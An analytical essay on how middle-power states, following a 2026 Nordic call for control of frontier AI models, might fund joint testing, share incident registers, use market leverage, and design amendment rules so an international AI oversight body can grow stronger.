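"Middle power" is a contested term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses it for advanced economies outside the two countries where companies develop frontier models. Other writers apply it to any influential state that is not a great power.

Such states have begun to act together. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an agency within the UN modelled on the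 IAEA. But according to the Greek news site Enikos, he told Politico that the agency's link to the UN should be left open so that nobody rejected it for that reason alone.

The call neither defines the thresholds nor sets up an agency or a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain and France were missing from the original list. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham nevertheless promised British leadership on a global AI agreement, and that AI will be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. As chair, Britain could bring the call to the G20, where the United States and China are both members.

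Middle powers cannot match the leaders' spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate of almost $286 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025. It also puts the expected capital investments of five American companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it in AI infrastructure. Testing is far cheaper than development. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, less than one eight-thousandth of that $700 billion. Several countries could afford a joint laboratory of the same size, but they would need to recruit enough experts. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends small partnerships that combine complementary strengths rather than attempts at independence.

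Without either power, these states could test every released model, publish the results, and help countries that have no testers of their own. They could test unreleased models only if companies volunteered them. They could also run an incident register. California already requires developers to report some serious incidents, and Tanner and colleagues report that the state has worked with New York on a common definition. If a middle-power register used the same definition, American companies could send it nearly the same report they file at home, and the US government would not have to join.

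### Whether they can bring either power in

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want middle powers to use their markets as leverage. Under their proposal, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU member states would admit only AI products that had passed agreed tests and independent audits. A company selling to all of them would probably find it simpler to test every model than to build a separate version for each market.

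A shared rule could work on companies because they need foreign customers to recover their enormous investments, and it would prevent them from playing one country off against another. But although more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Nordic call by late October, the original list did not include India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil. India, Japan and South Korea did sign the American supply-chain declaration in November. So the countries with the most valuable markets and factories often have the most to lose from a dispute with Washington.

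It is also hard for governments to threaten to refuse American models if they fear losing them. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Washington might also answer market restrictions with tariffs. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and components that American companies need, but cutting off these supplies would hurt their own firms and endanger their alliances. They have already restricted some sales to China, so they have less left to threaten Beijing with.

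Middle powers are therefore more likely to change what American companies do than to persuade the American government to join a body. They may have more influence over China on some subjects, because China wants foreign customers for its models and values support from developing countries. If WAICO members such as Brazil and South Africa insisted on independent tests before buying Chinese systems, Beijing would have to respond to its own partners. Open-weight models complicate this, because users can download them even if their government disapproves.

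### Would a body built for today's governments stay weak?

Designing a body to suit Trump and Xi could preserve their objections long after they leave office. Founders might promise never to inspect anything, or require every member's consent to change the rules. Later governments would inherit those limits, and could point to the existing body as a reason not to build a better one. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, received their veto in 1945, and any amendment to remove it needs the approval of all five.

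Supporters of starting small can reply that the IAEA's limited early safeguards grew into a system of intrusive inspections. They can add that waiting would delay the years of practice that testers and incident officers need before a crisis. But the IAEA's inspections expanded because a later treaty obliged most countries to accept them, and because the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 exposed how much inspectors had missed. A weak AI body would not necessarily benefit from a similar treaty or discovery.

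The rules for amending the body's powers matter more than the powers it starts with. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the protocol's list. The vote binds all parties without new ratifications. The United States and China would probably reject such a rule for limits on AI training, but they might accept it for technical matters, such as which incidents to report or how to run a test. Founders could also add optional agreements for states willing to do more, and a date on which the body would close unless its members renewed it.

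The objection is weakest against a testing laboratory or a register of incidents, and strongest against a plan that gives the United States and China permanent control, because neither would easily give it up. If a later American government wanted a stronger body, it could build a new one and hire the same staff.
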